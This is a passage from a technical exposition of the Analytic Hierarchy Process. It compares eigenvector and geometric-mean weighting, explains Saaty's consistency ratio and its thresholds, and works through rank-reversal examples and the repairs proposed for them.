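The two methods can also disagree when the intensities are weaker. Petróczy and Csató studied how Formula One could divide its prize money, comparing each pair of teams by the ratio of how often each team's cars beat the other's. Raising all the ratios to a power makes the division more or less unequal, depending on the power. Bozóki and Csató report that for the 2014 season, the geometric mean gives Ferrari more than McLaren at every power, while the eigenvector gives McLaren more once the power exceeds 0.11. At that power a ratio of 10 shrinks to about 1.3, so the comparisons can be only slightly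 inconsistent.

With the eigenvector method, an item can also fall in the ranking after it is judged more favorably. In one matrix of six items, item 1 is judged 0.3 times as important as item 2 and has a slightly larger weight than item 5. If the judge raises the 0.3 to 0.5, item 1 drops below item 5, although no comparison involving item 5 has changed. This cannot happen with the geometric mean, because a larger entry can only raise the product of its row.

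This looks like the least worrying of the five weaknesses. The six-item matrix has a consistency ratio of about 0.45. Csató and Petróczy searched for similar changes of rank by moving one judgment at a time up the 1-to-9 scale, and found none in the 24 million possible four-item matrices. They also sampled five to ten million random matrices for each size from five to nine items. They found no such changes when the consistency ratio was below 0.2, and a frequency of only about 2 per cent in very inconsistent matrices.

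The eigenvector can also fit the judgments worse than it needs to, even when the matrix is acceptably consistent. Suppose a judge considers item 1 to be 2 times as important as item 2, 4 times as important as item 3 and 7 times as important as item 4. The judge also considers item 2 to be 3 times as important as item 3 and 2 times as important as item 4, and item 3 to be 3 times as important as item 4. The consistency ratio is 0.07. The eigenvector weights are 0.516, 0.263, 0.142 and 0.079, so the ratios of item 1 to the other three are 1.96, 3.63 and 6.52, all lower than the judge's. Raising the weight of item 1 by about 2 per cent changes these ratios to 2.00, 3.71 and 6.66, which are all closer to the judgments, and doesn't affect the ratios among the other items.

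The original weights are Pareto inefficient, meaning that other weights would match at least one comparison more closely and none less closely. Furtado and Johnson found inefficient eigenvectors in around 10 per cent of random matrices with four, five or six items, and in fewer than 1 per cent with 17 or more. The geometric mean is always efficient.

Efficiency rules out some weights but does not determine which to choose. Furtado and Johnson (2026) describe all the efficient weights for a matrix of four items in *Rank Reversals in Efficient Vectors for Pairwise Comparisons*. The judge had rated item 2 twice as important as item 3, but across the efficient weights, item 2 ranges from a quarter as important as item 3 to four times as important. Furtado and Johnson suggest preferring weights that contradict as few as possible of the judge's direct answers about which item in a pair is more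 important, and they prove that some efficient set of weights always reaches this minimum.

### Keeping the order of the judgments

In *A critical analysis of the eigenvalue method used to derive priorities*, Bana e Costa and Vansnick (2008) base their objection on the strength of preferences as well as their direction. They argue that if a judge says A beats B by more than C beats D, the weight of A divided by that of B should be larger than the weight of C divided by that of D. They call this the condition of order preservation and require it whenever some set of weights can satisfy it.

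In one example from Bana e Costa and Vansnick, a judge compares five items with a consistency ratio of 0.05. The judge strongly prefers item 1 to item 4 (a score of 5) and very strongly prefers item 4 to item 5 (a score of 7). The eigenvector weights are 0.426, 0.281, 0.165, 0.101 and 0.027. They make item 1 about 4.2 times as important as item 4, but item 4 only about 3.7 times as important as item 5, so the weaker preference gets the larger ratio. With other weights, such as 0.385, 0.275, 0.195, 0.125 and 0.020, the ratios follow the order of all ten judgments. Bana e Costa and Vansnick also found five violations of this order in the national-wealth example that Saaty used in 1977 to test his method.

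The geometric mean has the same problem. On the same five-item matrix it gives ratios of 4.3 and 3.8, which are also in the wrong order. Bana e Costa and Vansnick say that their criticism applies to any method that does not build in the condition.

Mazurek and Kułakowski (2019), in *Satisfaction of the Condition of Order Preservation*, simulated up to a million matrices with three to nine items and found almost no difference between the eigenvector and geometric mean methods. In the less inconsistent matrices, the methods kept the direction of the judge's preference in about 90 per cent of pairs, and kept the order of strength in about 96 per cent of comparisons between two preferences. With five items, the eigenvector kept the direction of 89.7 per cent of pairs and the geometric mean 89.9 per cent.

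Sometimes no weights can satisfy the condition. Suppose a judge prefers item 1 to item 3 by more than item 2 to item 4, and also prefers item 3 to item 4 by more than item 1 to item 2. The first statement requires *w*<sub>1</sub>/*w*<sub>3</sub> to be greater than *w*<sub>2</sub>/*w*<sub>4</sub>, which means that *w*<sub>1</sub>/*w*<sub>2</sub> must be greater than *w*<sub>3</sub>/*w*<sub>4</sub>. The second statement requires the opposite. Bana e Costa and Vansnick think that an analyst should find such conflicts and discuss them with the judge before calculating any weights. The judgments in their example have a consistency ratio of only 0.03, so they would pass Saaty's test.

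Defenders of AHP replied that the judge's inconsistent answers, rather than the calculation, cause the violations. A consistent matrix never violates the condition. But in the five-item example, some weights would keep the judge's order, and neither method produces them.

### Saaty's argument that the eigenvector is necessary

Saaty (2003), in *Decision-Making with the AHP*, treated a judge's direct comparison of two items as only part of the evidence, because the matrix also compares them indirectly, through the other items. He therefore did not accept that the best weights are those closest to the judgments by some measure of distance. Multiplying the matrix by itself brings in the indirect comparisons.

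Saaty's main argument is that weights should be stable. Multiplying the judgments by any proposed weights and adding up the rows, as AHP does when it combines scores across criteria, gives a new set of weights for the same items. If the new set differs from the old one, the analyst could repeat the step and get yet another, with no reason to stop at any of them. Proper weights must therefore reproduce themselves, apart from a constant multiple. This requirement is *Ax* = *cx*, and by Perron's theorem only the principal eigenvector meets it with positive numbers. He limits the claim to nearly consistent matrices. If a matrix is not nearly consistent, he wants the judges to revise their answers before anyone talks about weights.

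The mathematics is sound, but it makes the eigenvector the natural choice only for someone who has already decided to add up the rows and to ask how much better, rather than how much worse, each item is. Each row holds *n* estimates of one item's weight, one from its comparison with each item, and Saaty combines them with an ordinary average. If an analyst uses a geometric mean instead, the only weights that reproduce themselves are the geometric-mean weights, and a single round reaches them from any starting point. Ratios are usually averaged geometrically, and Saaty himself does so when he pools the answers of several people. The argument also applies equally well when the question is how much worse each item is, and the weights it then selects can put a different item first.

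### Combining several people's judgments

When a decision involves more than one judge, an analyst can either pool their answers into a single matrix and calculate the weights from that, or calculate each person's weights separately and then average them.

Combining several people's answers requires a geometric mean. Suppose one person considers profitability 5 times as important as market share and another considers it 1/5 as important. The ordinary average is 2.6 in both directions, which would make each criterion 2.6 times as important as the other. The geometric mean is 1, so the two criteria are equally important. Aczél and Saaty proved in 1983 that, under a few reasonable conditions, the geometric mean is the only suitable average. An analyst can use a weighted geometric mean to give some people's answers more influence.

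With the eigenvector method, the two ways can produce different winners even when the judges agree on the winner. Bozóki and Csató use an example from Pérez and Mokotoff with two judges and five items. Both judges consider most pairs equal. The first says that item 1 is twice as important as item 3, item 2 twice as important as item 4, and item 3 twice as important as item 5. The second gives the same answers with items 3 and 5 swapped.

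| Item | First judge | Second judge | Average of the two | Eigenvector of the pooled matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0.227 |
| 2 | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.231 |
| 3 | 0.203 | 0.172 | 0.187 | 0.184 |
| 4 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.174 |
| 5 | 0.172 | 0.203 | 0.187 | 0.184 |

Item 1 comes first for both judges, but item 2 comes first for the group. Both judges rate item 2 twice as important as item 4, so its advantage stays at 2 in the pooled matrix. Item 1 is twice as important as item 3 for one judge and twice as important as item 5 for the other, so pooling gives it two advantages of √2, or about 1.41. These add up to 2.83, less than the sum of 3 from the entries 2 and 1 in item 2's row. Both pairs have a product of 2, so the geometric-mean method ties items 1 and 2 for the group, as it does for each judge.

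*Eigenvector Method and rank reversal in group decision making revisited* (Csató, 2017) showed that the same thing can happen with four items and acceptable consistency ratios, and traced it to right-left asymmetry. In a later example in the paper, two judges give opposite answers to every comparison, so that whenever one says 9 the other says 1/9. Pooling their answers gives a matrix full of 1s and equal weights for all four items, which seems right for two people whose views cancel out. Yet the eigenvector gives item 2 more weight than item 1 for both judges, by 0.350 to 0.324 for one and 0.091 to 0.089 for the other. Averaging their weights would therefore put item 2 ahead of item 1.

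If an analyst uses geometric means both to calculate weights and to combine people's answers, pooling the answers first gives the same result as calculating each person's weights first and then combining them. This is a practical reason for groups to prefer the geometric mean, since nobody has to defend the order of the steps.

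## The consistency ratio

The judge of the Greek firms gave three conflicting answers. Two of them together make profitability 9 times as important as market share, but the third makes it 5 times as important. Saaty's consistency ratio measures how far a matrix is from perfect consistency, which requires *a*<sub>ij</sub> × *a*<sub>jk</sub> = *a*<sub>ik</sub> for every three items. By convention, an analyst who finds a ratio above 0.1 asks the judge to reconsider.

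### Why the largest eigenvalue is at least *n*

For the judge's answers λ<sub>max</sub> is 3.039, slightly more than the number of items. It can never be less, and Saaty's proof also shows what the excess measures. Divide each judgment by the ratio of the two weights that the eigenvector gives, and call the result an error factor:

*e*<sub>ij</sub> = *a*<sub>ij</sub> × *w*<sub>j</sub> / *w*<sub>i</sub>

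An error factor of 1 means that the judgment and the weights agree exactly. The error factors in any row *i* add up to λ<sub>max</sub>, which follows from dividing row *i* of the equation *Aw* = λ<sub>max</sub>*w* by *w*<sub>i</sub>. The sum over all *n* rows is therefore *n*λ<sub>max</sub>.

That sum contains *n* ones from the diagonal. It also contains an error factor and its reciprocal for every pair of items, since *a*<sub>ji</sub> is the reciprocal of *a*<sub>ij</sub>. A positive number plus its reciprocal is at least 2, and it equals 2 only if the number is 1. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the sum is at least *n* + *n*(*n* − 1) = *n*². Dividing by *n* shows that λ<sub>max</sub> is at least *n*. It equals *n* only when every judgment matches the weights and the matrix is therefore consistent.

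For each pair of the firms' criteria, the error factor is 1.216 in one direction and its reciprocal, 0.822, in the other, and the two add up to 2.039. The total for the three pairs, plus the three ones on the diagonal, is 9.116, and a third of that is 3.039.

### From the eigenvalue to the ratio

Saaty's consistency index turns the excess into an average:

CI = (λ<sub>max</sub> − *n*) / (*n* − 1)

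The index for the firms' criteria is 0.039 / 2 = 0.019. Saaty showed in 1977 that twice the index is approximately the variance of the judgment errors if the errors are small. Here the variance is about 0.039, and its square root is about 0.20. The judge's answers therefore differ from the ratios of the weights by about 20 per cent, which agrees with the error factors of 1.22 and 0.82.

The index alone is hard to interpret, because random answers produce a larger CI when there are more items. Saaty therefore divides it by the random index, RI, which is the average CI of matrices whose entries come at random from the numbers 1 to 9 and their reciprocals:

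CR = CI / RI

The usual random index for three items is 0.58, so the judge's consistency ratio is 0.019 / 0.58 = 0.03. The answers pass easily.

### Finding the odd answer

Suppose the judge had said that market share is 3 times as important as productivity, so the entry for productivity against market share is 1/3 instead of 3. Then λ<sub>max</sub> rises to 3.295, the consistency index to 0.147 and the consistency ratio to 0.25. The weights become 0.65 for profitability, 0.22 for market share and 0.13 for productivity.

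With three items, no calculation can single out the mistaken answer, because the eigenvector spreads the conflict evenly. All three answers are now off by a factor of 1.71. The judge could remove the conflict by changing any one of them:

- profitability against market share, from 5 to 1
- profitability against productivity, from 3 to 15, which the scale does not allow
- productivity against market share, from 1/3 to 1.67

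Only the judge knows which change comes closest to what they meant. Saaty mentions the common mistake of entering the reciprocal of the intended number. If that happened here, changing 1/3 back to 3 restores the ratio of 0.03.

With more items, the other answers help to locate the mistake. In Saaty's example, a family buying a house compared eight criteria and got a consistency ratio of 0.17. The largest error factor, 5.32, was for their judgment that the neighbourhood was 6 times as important as the condition of the house. Saaty removed this judgment to see what the others implied. He put zeros in its two cells, changed the diagonal entries for neighbourhood and condition from 1 to 2, and recalculated the eigenvector. In the new weights, condition was 2.2 times as important as neighbourhood. Changing the 6 to 1/2 lowered the ratio to 0.083 and moved neighbourhood from second place to fourth.

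Saaty also calculated how fast λ<sub>max</sub> changes as each entry changes. By that measure the family should first reconsider the age of the house against its financing, an entry of 1/8. The two tests disagree because the rate measures the effect of adding a fixed amount to an entry, and adding 1 to an entry of 1/8 multiplies it by nine, while adding 1 to an entry of 6 raises it by only a sixth. Multiplying each rate by its entry gives the effect of an equal percentage change, and neighbourhood against condition then comes first again.

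In *On reducing inconsistency of pairwise comparison matrices below an acceptance threshold*, Bozóki, Fülöp and Poesz find the smallest number of entries that would have to change for a matrix to pass the consistency test. If changing one or two is enough, the judge may have miswritten them. They treat the result as a warning and leave any change to the judge.

Other programs correct the matrix automatically. Ishizaka and Siraj (2020), in *Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks*, warn that this leaves the judge with no control over the new numbers. They think a judge may give in even to software that only makes suggestions, and end up with an unwanted ranking. Saaty also opposed forcing small changes on a matrix that is already nearly consistent, because the choice of entries would be arbitrary and could distort the weights.

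### Where the 0.1 comes from

Saaty's 1977 paper contains two tests. In the first, he compared the consistency index with its standard deviation and accepted any index up to 2. This excludes almost nothing, because the random matrices in the same paper have an average index below 1.5 on the 1-to-9 scale. In the second, he compared the index with that random average and suggested that the ratio should be very small, for example "of the order of 0.1", but he gave no argument for that number.

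According to Obata and Shiraishi, Saaty first applied the limit of 0.1 to the consistency index and only later to the ratio, and the limit had no theoretical basis. Bozóki and colleagues cite a 1982 statistical analysis by Luis Vargas to support the limit, but add that any acceptance rule is somewhat heuristic.

The random averages have also changed since 1977, when Saaty used only 50 random matrices of each size. The last column of the table gives more recent values for four to ten items, as listed by Csató and Bozóki (2026) in *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications*.

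| Number of items | Saaty's 1977 sample | Commonly used table | Recent values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.416 | 0.58 | 0.524 |
| 4 | 0.851 | 0.90 | 0.884 |
| 5 | 1.115 | 1.12 | 1.109 |
| 6 | 1.150 | 1.24 | 1.249 |
| 7 | 1.345 | 1.32 | 1.341 |
| 8 | 1.334 | 1.41 | 1.404 |
| 9 | 1.315 | 1.45 | 1.451 |
| 10 | 1.420 | 1.49 | 1.486 |

The average should rise steadily with the number of items, but in the 1977 sample it falls between seven and nine. The sample also gave a higher average for three items on a 1-to-7 scale (0.515) than on the 1-to-9 scale (0.416), although the wider scale allows larger conflicts. Both oddities suggest that the sample was small.

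The random index for three items can be calculated exactly, without a sample. Let *t* be the indirect answer divided by the direct one, which is 9/5 = 1.8 for the judge of the firms. With three items, λ<sub>max</sub> is always 1 + *t*<sup>1/3</sup> + *t*<sup>−1/3</sup>. When the three answers are independent and random, the average of *t*<sup>1/3</sup> is the product of three averages. Each equals the average cube root of the 17 values on the scale, 1.1509, because the scale contains the reciprocal of every value. The average of *t*<sup>−1/3</sup> is the same, so the random index is 1.1509³ − 1 = 0.524.

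The usual 0.58 is therefore about a tenth too high, and dividing by it makes judges look slightly more consistent than they are. Using 0.524 changes the two ratios for the firms' criteria from 0.033 and 0.25 to 0.037 and 0.28, but both verdicts stay the same.

The random index also depends on the scale, so an analyst who uses a different scale needs a different index. For six items, Saaty's 1977 averages were 0.479 on a 1-to-5 scale, 1.150 on the 1-to-9 scale and 16.096 on a 1-to-90 scale. A consistency index of 0.09 is 8 per cent of the random average on the 1-to-9 scale but 19 per cent on the 1-to-5 scale.

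In 1994 Saaty lowered the limit to 0.05 for three items and 0.08 for four. The firms' judge still passes.

### Rival indices

Researchers dissatisfied with the 0.1 rule have proposed dozens of other measures, which Pant, Kumar and Mazurek (2024) survey in *An Overview and Comparison of Axiomatization Structures Regarding Inconsistency Indices' Properties*. Many start from the ratio *t* between the indirect and direct answers in each triad, or set of three items.

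Waldemar Koczkodaj's index, published in 1993, depends only on the worst triad. It equals 1 − 1/*T*, where *T* is the largest value of *t* or 1/*t* in the matrix. It is 0 for a consistent matrix and approaches 1 as the worst conflict grows.

The geometric consistency index (GCI) is used with geometric-mean weights. It equals the sum of the squared logarithms of the error factors, one for each pair of items, multiplied by 2/((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)).

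José Ignacio Peláez and María Teresa Lamata proposed CI* in 2003 as the average of *t* + 1/*t* − 2 over all triads.

The next table gives all four measures for the firms' criteria, with productivity against market share first at 3 and then at 1/3.

| Measure | Entry of 3 (*t* = 1.8) | Entry of 1/3 (*t* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency ratio | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Koczkodaj's index | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Geometric consistency index | 0.12 | 0.86 |
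| CI* | 0.36 | 3.20 |

With three items, Saaty's ratio and Koczkodaj's index always rank matrices in the same order, because there is only one triad and both measures rise the more its comparisons conflict. Bozóki and Rapcsák (2008) give an exact conversion between the two for this case in *On Saaty's and Koczkodaj's inconsistencies of pairwise comparison matrices*.

With more items, an average can hide a serious conflict. Ishizaka and Siraj give a matrix of five items, *a* to *e*, with a consistency ratio of 0.07:

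| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 1/2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| *b* | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| *c* | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| *d* | 1/5 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| *e* | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The judge considers *a* half as important as *b*, and *b* as important as *e*, so *a* should be half as important as *e*. The judge instead rated it 4 times as important. Ishizaka and Siraj doubt that anyone holds such a view. Koczkodaj's index for this matrix is 0.875, which is worse than the 0.80 for the firms' criteria with the reversed entry. By the consistency ratio, this matrix is the better of the two, with 0.07 against 0.25.

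A judge who looks only at the worst triad may fix it in a way that makes other triads less consistent, because each judgment belongs to *n* − 2 triads. Suppose the judge changes *a* against *e* from 4 to 1/2. The triad of *a*, *b* and *e* becomes perfectly consistent, but the new value conflicts with the comparisons involving *c* and *d*, and CI* rises from 0.97 to 1.06. Changing *a* against *b* from 1/2 to 4 instead also makes the triad consistent, and CI* falls to 0.39.

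Pant and colleagues describe a related dispute. Koczkodaj and Ryszard Szwarc thought it reasonable to expect that worsening one triad could never make the whole matrix more consistent. Matteo Brunelli replied with a five-item matrix in which worsening one triad improved the others that shared the changed judgment.

Several researchers have proposed axioms that an acceptable inconsistency index should satisfy. Brunelli and Michele Fedrizzi require, for example, that reordering the items leaves the index unchanged and that raising every judgment to a power above 1 never lowers it. Such conditions can exclude a badly behaved index, but they do not set the value above which judgments are too inconsistent. Pant and colleagues note that many indices have no published limit of this kind, and that different indices often give conflicting results. Juan Aguarón and José María Moreno-Jiménez did set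 limits for the geometric consistency index, of about 0.31 for three items, 0.35 for four and 0.37 for more, but they chose them to match a consistency ratio of 0.1.

### Whether 0.1 means the same at every size

Those limits help show how much error the 0.1 rule tolerates. The geometric consistency index estimates the variance of a judge's errors on a logarithmic scale, correcting for the part of the error that the weights absorb. Taking the square root of each limit and converting back from logarithms gives a typical error factor of about 1.75 for three items and 1.84 for five or more. By this measure, a judge at the limit makes errors of nearly the same size whatever the number of items.

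However, the test is less reliable for small matrices. Three items form only one triad, so a careless judge can pass by luck, whereas nine items form 84 triads, and careless answers are very unlikely to agree across all of them. This is a reason to set a stricter limit for small matrices, as Saaty did from 1994.

Obata and Shiraishi approached the question by removing items. If a judge compares five items, removing one leaves the matrix that the same judge would have given for the other four. They argue that an index can be compared across matrices of different sizes only if its value for the full matrix equals the average of its values for the smaller matrices made by removing one item at a time. They prove that CI* has this property.

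Their example is a matrix of five items. The next table shows CI* for the full matrix and after dropping each item.

| Item dropped | None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CI* | 2.48 | 4.25 | 4.97 | 0.48 | 2.58 | 0.13 |

The last five values average 2.48, as they should, and show that removing either item 3 or item 5 nearly eliminates the conflict. The judge rated item 3 equal to item 4, and item 5 three times as important as item 4, which implies that item 5 is three times as important as item 3. But when comparing the two directly, the judge rated item 3 five times as important as item 5.

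Obata and Shiraishi then generated 3,000 random matrices for each size from four to seven items. The consistency ratio of the full matrix was close to the average ratio of the smaller matrices with five or more items, but noticeably different with four. Dividing by the random index seems to correct for matrix size from five items upwards, by a criterion that Obata and Shiraishi chose themselves. This supports using the same limit for those sizes, but it is not evidence that the limit should be 0.1.

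### Missing comparisons

Some people stop before the end of a long questionnaire, which leaves a matrix with gaps. An analyst can still calculate weights from it, as long as a chain of comparisons links every item to every other. One method fills the gaps with the values that make λ<sub>max</sub> as small as possible.

Filling the gaps in this way makes a matrix look more consistent than a judge's own answers would. If there are only *n* − 1 comparisons, linked in a chain, nothing can conflict and the consistency index is zero. Random matrices with gaps therefore also have a lower average index, and the usual random index makes the test too lenient. Csató and Bozóki report the averages for up to nine gaps, including these:

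| Missing comparisons | 4 items | 5 items | 6 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.884 | 1.109 | 1.249 |
| 1 | 0.583 | 0.925 | 1.128 |
| 2 | 0.306 | 0.739 | 1.007 |
| 3 | 0.053 | 0.557 | 0.883 |

For *m* missing comparisons, a good approximation is the complete matrix's random index multiplied by 1 − 2*m*/((*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)).

The corrected index lets an analyst check answers as they come in. Csató and Bozóki illustrate this with an experiment in which a person compared six summer houses. With the ordinary random index, the consistency ratio stays below 0.1 throughout. With the corrected one, it jumps after the seventh answer, when the person rated house 2 as 7 times as attractive as house 4. Earlier, the person had rated house 1 twice as attractive as house 2 and 7 times as attractive as house 5, house 5 three times as attractive as house 6, and house 6 three times as attractive as house 4.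 Together, these earlier answers imply that house 2 is 31.5 times as attractive as house 4. The scale stops at 9, so some conflict between the answers was unavoidable.

The random index depends on which comparisons are missing as well as how many. Ágoston and Csató (2026), in *Refined thresholds for inconsistency*, studied four items with two missing comparisons. If the missing comparisons share an item, the other three items are all compared with one another, and no choice of missing values can reduce the conflict among them. The random index is 0.317 in this case and 0.265 when the missing comparisons share no item. The value of 0.306 in the table is an average for missing comparisons in random positions.

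The difference can change whether a set of judgments passes. In one of their examples, the judge says item 1 is twice as important as item 2, item 2 is 4 times as important as item 3, and item 3 is twice as important as item 4. Those answers imply that item 1 is 16 times as important as item 4, but the judge answered 5. The consistency index is 0.028. Dividing by 0.306 gives 0.093, which passes, and dividing by the correct 0.265 gives 0.107, which fails.

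Ágoston and Csató checked all 83,521 possible sets of four answers for each pattern of missing comparisons. Using the correct index changes whether a set passes the consistency test in 1,156 cases when the missing comparisons share no item, and in 248 when they share one. This matters most for questionnaires that leave out the same comparisons for everyone, because the error then affects every respondent in the same way.

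Their counts also show that the chance of random answers passing the 0.1 rule varies. With four items and two gaps, 16.3 per cent of random matrices pass when the gaps share no item and 14.8 per cent when they share one, although the limit is stricter in the first case. With five items, only about 1.2 per cent pass when there are two gaps, and 10 to 11 per cent when there are five. Passing the test is therefore much stronger evidence of careful answers in some questionnaires than in others.

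### Consistent answers can be wrong

Saaty called consistency "a necessary but not a sufficient condition" for good judgments. Answers can be perfectly consistent and still be far from reality. He also pointed out that making a matrix more consistent does not necessarily bring the weights closer to the true ones.

A bored judge who calls every pair of criteria equally important gets a consistency ratio of zero. So does a judge of the Greek firms who rates market share 6 times as important as profitability and twice as important as productivity, and productivity 3 times as important as profitability. This judge's weights are 0.6 for market share, 0.3 for productivity and 0.1 for profitability, the reverse of the order given by the first judge of those firms. The consistency ratio cannot show which of these two judges understands the industry better.

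The claim that consistency is necessary also needs a qualification, because judgments that fail the 0.1 rule can still give accurate weights. In 1977 Saaty reported an experiment in which two groups judged the relative brightness of four identical objects at different distances from a light. By the laws of optics, the weights should have been 0.61, 0.22, 0.11 and 0.06. One group's λ<sub>max</sub> was 4.1, for a consistency ratio of 0.04, and its weights were 0.62, 0.22, 0.10 and 0.06. The other group's λ<sub>max</sub> was 4.39, for a ratio of 0.14, which would fail the 0.1 rule. Its weights were 0.61, 0.24, 0.10 and 0.05, all within 0.02 of the correct values.

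## From weights to a ranking, and why the ranking can reverse

Each pairwise comparison matrix gives the weights for one set of items, such as the subcriteria under one criterion. To rank the alternatives, an analyst multiplies the weights along each path from the goal down to an alternative, then adds the products for each alternative. AHP users call this step synthesis.

Wedley and Wijnmalen (2004), in *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals*, use a hierarchy with two alternatives, A1 and A2. The criteria are C1, with a weight of 0.55, and C2, with 0.45. C1 has three subcriteria, C11, C12 and C13, with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. C2 has two, C21 and C22, with 0.5 each. The weight of C11 in the whole decision is therefore 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33. C12 and C13 get 0.11 each, and C21 and C22 get 0.225 each.

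Judges also compare the alternatives under each subcriterion, and the scores sum to 1, as weights do. On C21, for example, A2 is four times as good as A1, so the scores are 0.8 and 0.2. The total for A1 is

0.33 × 0.5 + 0.11 × 0.8 + 0.11 × 0.4 + 0.225 × 0.2 + 0.225 × 0.6 = 0.477

and the total for A2 is 0.523, so A2 ranks first.

Analysts can treat measured data in the same way, by dividing each column by its sum. This works for only six of the Greek firms, because G and H have negative returns and AHP needs ratios between positive numbers. With the judged weights of 0.637 for profitability, 0.105 for market share and 0.258 for productivity, firm A scores 0.41, B 0.18, C 0.14, D 0.10, E 0.09 and F 0.07.

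### Adding an alternative

Suppose a third alternative, A3, joins A1 and A2. It ties with them on C11, does badly on C12 and C22, and does best on C13 and C21. The ratio between A1 and A2 stays the same on every subcriterion.

| Subcriterion | Weight | A1 alone with A2 | A2 alone with A1 | A1 with A3 added | A2 with A3 added | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C11 | 0.330 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
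| C12 | 0.110 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| C13 | 0.110 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| C21 | 0.225 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| C22 | 0.225 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Total | | 0.477 | 0.523 | 0.346 | 0.321 | 0.333 |

A1 now beats A2, although nobody has changed a judgment about either of them. If A3 drops out again, A2 returns to first place.

The ranking reverses because the scores on each subcriterion have to sum to 1 while the weights stay fixed. A3 takes half of the total on C21, so the scores of A1 and A2 there fall by half. It takes 70 per cent on C13, but only 10 per cent on each of C12 and C22. A2 led because of its scores on C13 and C21, where the scores shrink most. Its weighted advantage on those two subcriteria falls from 0.157 to 0.074, while A1's weighted advantage on C12 and C22 falls only from 0.111 to 0.100.

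Adding an alternative can change the ranking even if it is clearly worse than an existing one. *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP* (Schoner, 1991) starts with alternatives A and B, whose overall scores on two equally weighted criteria tie at 0.5. It then adds a third alternative that is worse than B on one criterion and equal to it on the other. A now beats B by 23/60 to 21/60. In this example, the tie would survive only if the new alternative took the same share of the total on both criteria.

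The Greek firms show the same effect with equal weights. Among firms B to F, E beats F by 0.171 to 0.168. When firm A is added, F beats E by 0.138 to 0.131. Firm A accounts for more than half of the six firms' combined return on capital but only 8 per cent of their combined market share. Adding it therefore shrinks E's advantages in return and productivity much more than F's advantage in market share. With the judged weights, the order of B to F is the same with or without A, because their totals are further apart.

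All these calculations assume perfectly consistent judgments. Inconsistent judgments can also cause reversals, even with a single criterion. In *An Analysis of Rank Preservation and Reversal in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Farkas and Rozsa (1996) altered one comparison in a consistent matrix and then added a copy of one of the items. They found conditions under which the two items in the altered comparison swap places after the copy is added. Normalising the scores differently would not prevent these reversals.

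### Removing a criterion on which everyone ties

Dropping a criterion on which all the alternatives tie can change the ranking, as Finan and Hurley found in 2002, even though such a criterion adds the same amount to every total. Wedley and Wijnmalen use a hierarchy from that paper in which the two alternatives, A1 and A2, tie on C11. Without C11, the weights of C12 and C13 under C1 rise from 0.2 each to 0.5 each, so that the weights under C1 still sum to 1. A1 then beats A2 by 0.51 to 0.49.

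Removing C11 raised the combined weight of C12 and C13 from 0.22 to 0.55, although nobody decided to make them more important. C2 still has a weight of 0.45. The change favours A1, because A1 is better on C12 and C13 taken together and A2 is better on C2.

With only one level of criteria, this cannot happen. Removing C11 takes 0.165 off both totals and leaves A1 with 0.312 and A2 with 0.358. Rescaling the remaining weights then divides both totals by the same number, so A2 stays ahead. Wedley and Wijnmalen show that this holds for any single-level hierarchy, even if the judges are inconsistent.

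When there are several levels, they multiply the weight of C1 by the share of the weight beneath it that remains, which lowers it from 0.55 to 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22. The totals for A1 and A2 are again 0.312 and 0.358. Saaty and colleagues also attribute the reversal to the rescaling. They advise keeping the tied criterion and giving every alternative a zero on it, which produces the same two totals. Wedley and Wijnmalen prefer not to remove the criterion at all, because removing it increases A2's lead over A1 from 10 to 15 per cent.

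### Repairs

An analyst can add A3 without changing the scores of A1 and A2 by keeping the original unit. A3 gets a score in proportion to theirs, even if the column then sums to more than 1. On C13, the scores are 0.4 for A1, 0.6 for A2 and 2.333 for A3.

If the scores must sum to 1, the analyst can adjust the weights instead. In the old unit, the C13 column now totals 3.333 and the C12 column 1.111. Multiplying each weight by its column's total and rescaling raises the weight of C13 from 0.11 to 0.218 and lowers that of C12 from 0.11 to 0.073.

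The linking pin method attaches each weight to one reference alternative rather than to the whole set. The reference alternative gets a score of 1, and the others get scores relative to it. Judges then compare, for example, the value of A1's performance on C12 with the value of A2's performance on C21. Adding or removing other alternatives doesn't affect these weights, but removing a reference alternative means setting new ones.

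The "ideal" mode of AHP divides each score by the best score on that subcriterion. The table shows how each method ranks the three alternatives.

| Method | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores sum to 1, weights fixed | 0.346 | 0.321 | 0.333 |
| Original unit | 0.477 | 0.523 | 0.684 |
| Adjusted weights | 0.283 | 0.311 | 0.406 |
| Linking pins | 0.841 | 0.922 | 1.206 |
| Divided by the best of the three | 0.729 | 0.716 | 0.722 |
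| Divided by the best of the original two | 0.795 | 0.843 | 1.096 |

The original unit, the adjusted weights and the linking pins are the same calculation in different units, so A2's total is 1.096 times A1's in each. A3 ranks first under all three but second in ordinary AHP.

Dividing by the best score does not prevent this reversal. A3 has the best score on C13 and C21, so adding it lowers the scores of A1 and A2 on those criteria, as before. The method preserves the ranking only when the new alternative is not the best on any criterion. Saaty and colleagues describe a stricter version in which the analyst finds the best scores once, from the first set of alternatives, and lets alternatives added later score more than 1. This is another way of fixing the unit, and it keeps A2 ahead of A1.

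Holder found the same weakness in a real decision. G. C. Roper-Lowe and J. A. Sharp had compared three computer operating systems for British Airways, dividing by the best scores. DB2 came out slightly ahead of TPF, and ACP came last. Holder removed ACP, which had the best score on some criteria, and recalculated. TPF then beat DB2 by 0.68 to 0.62.

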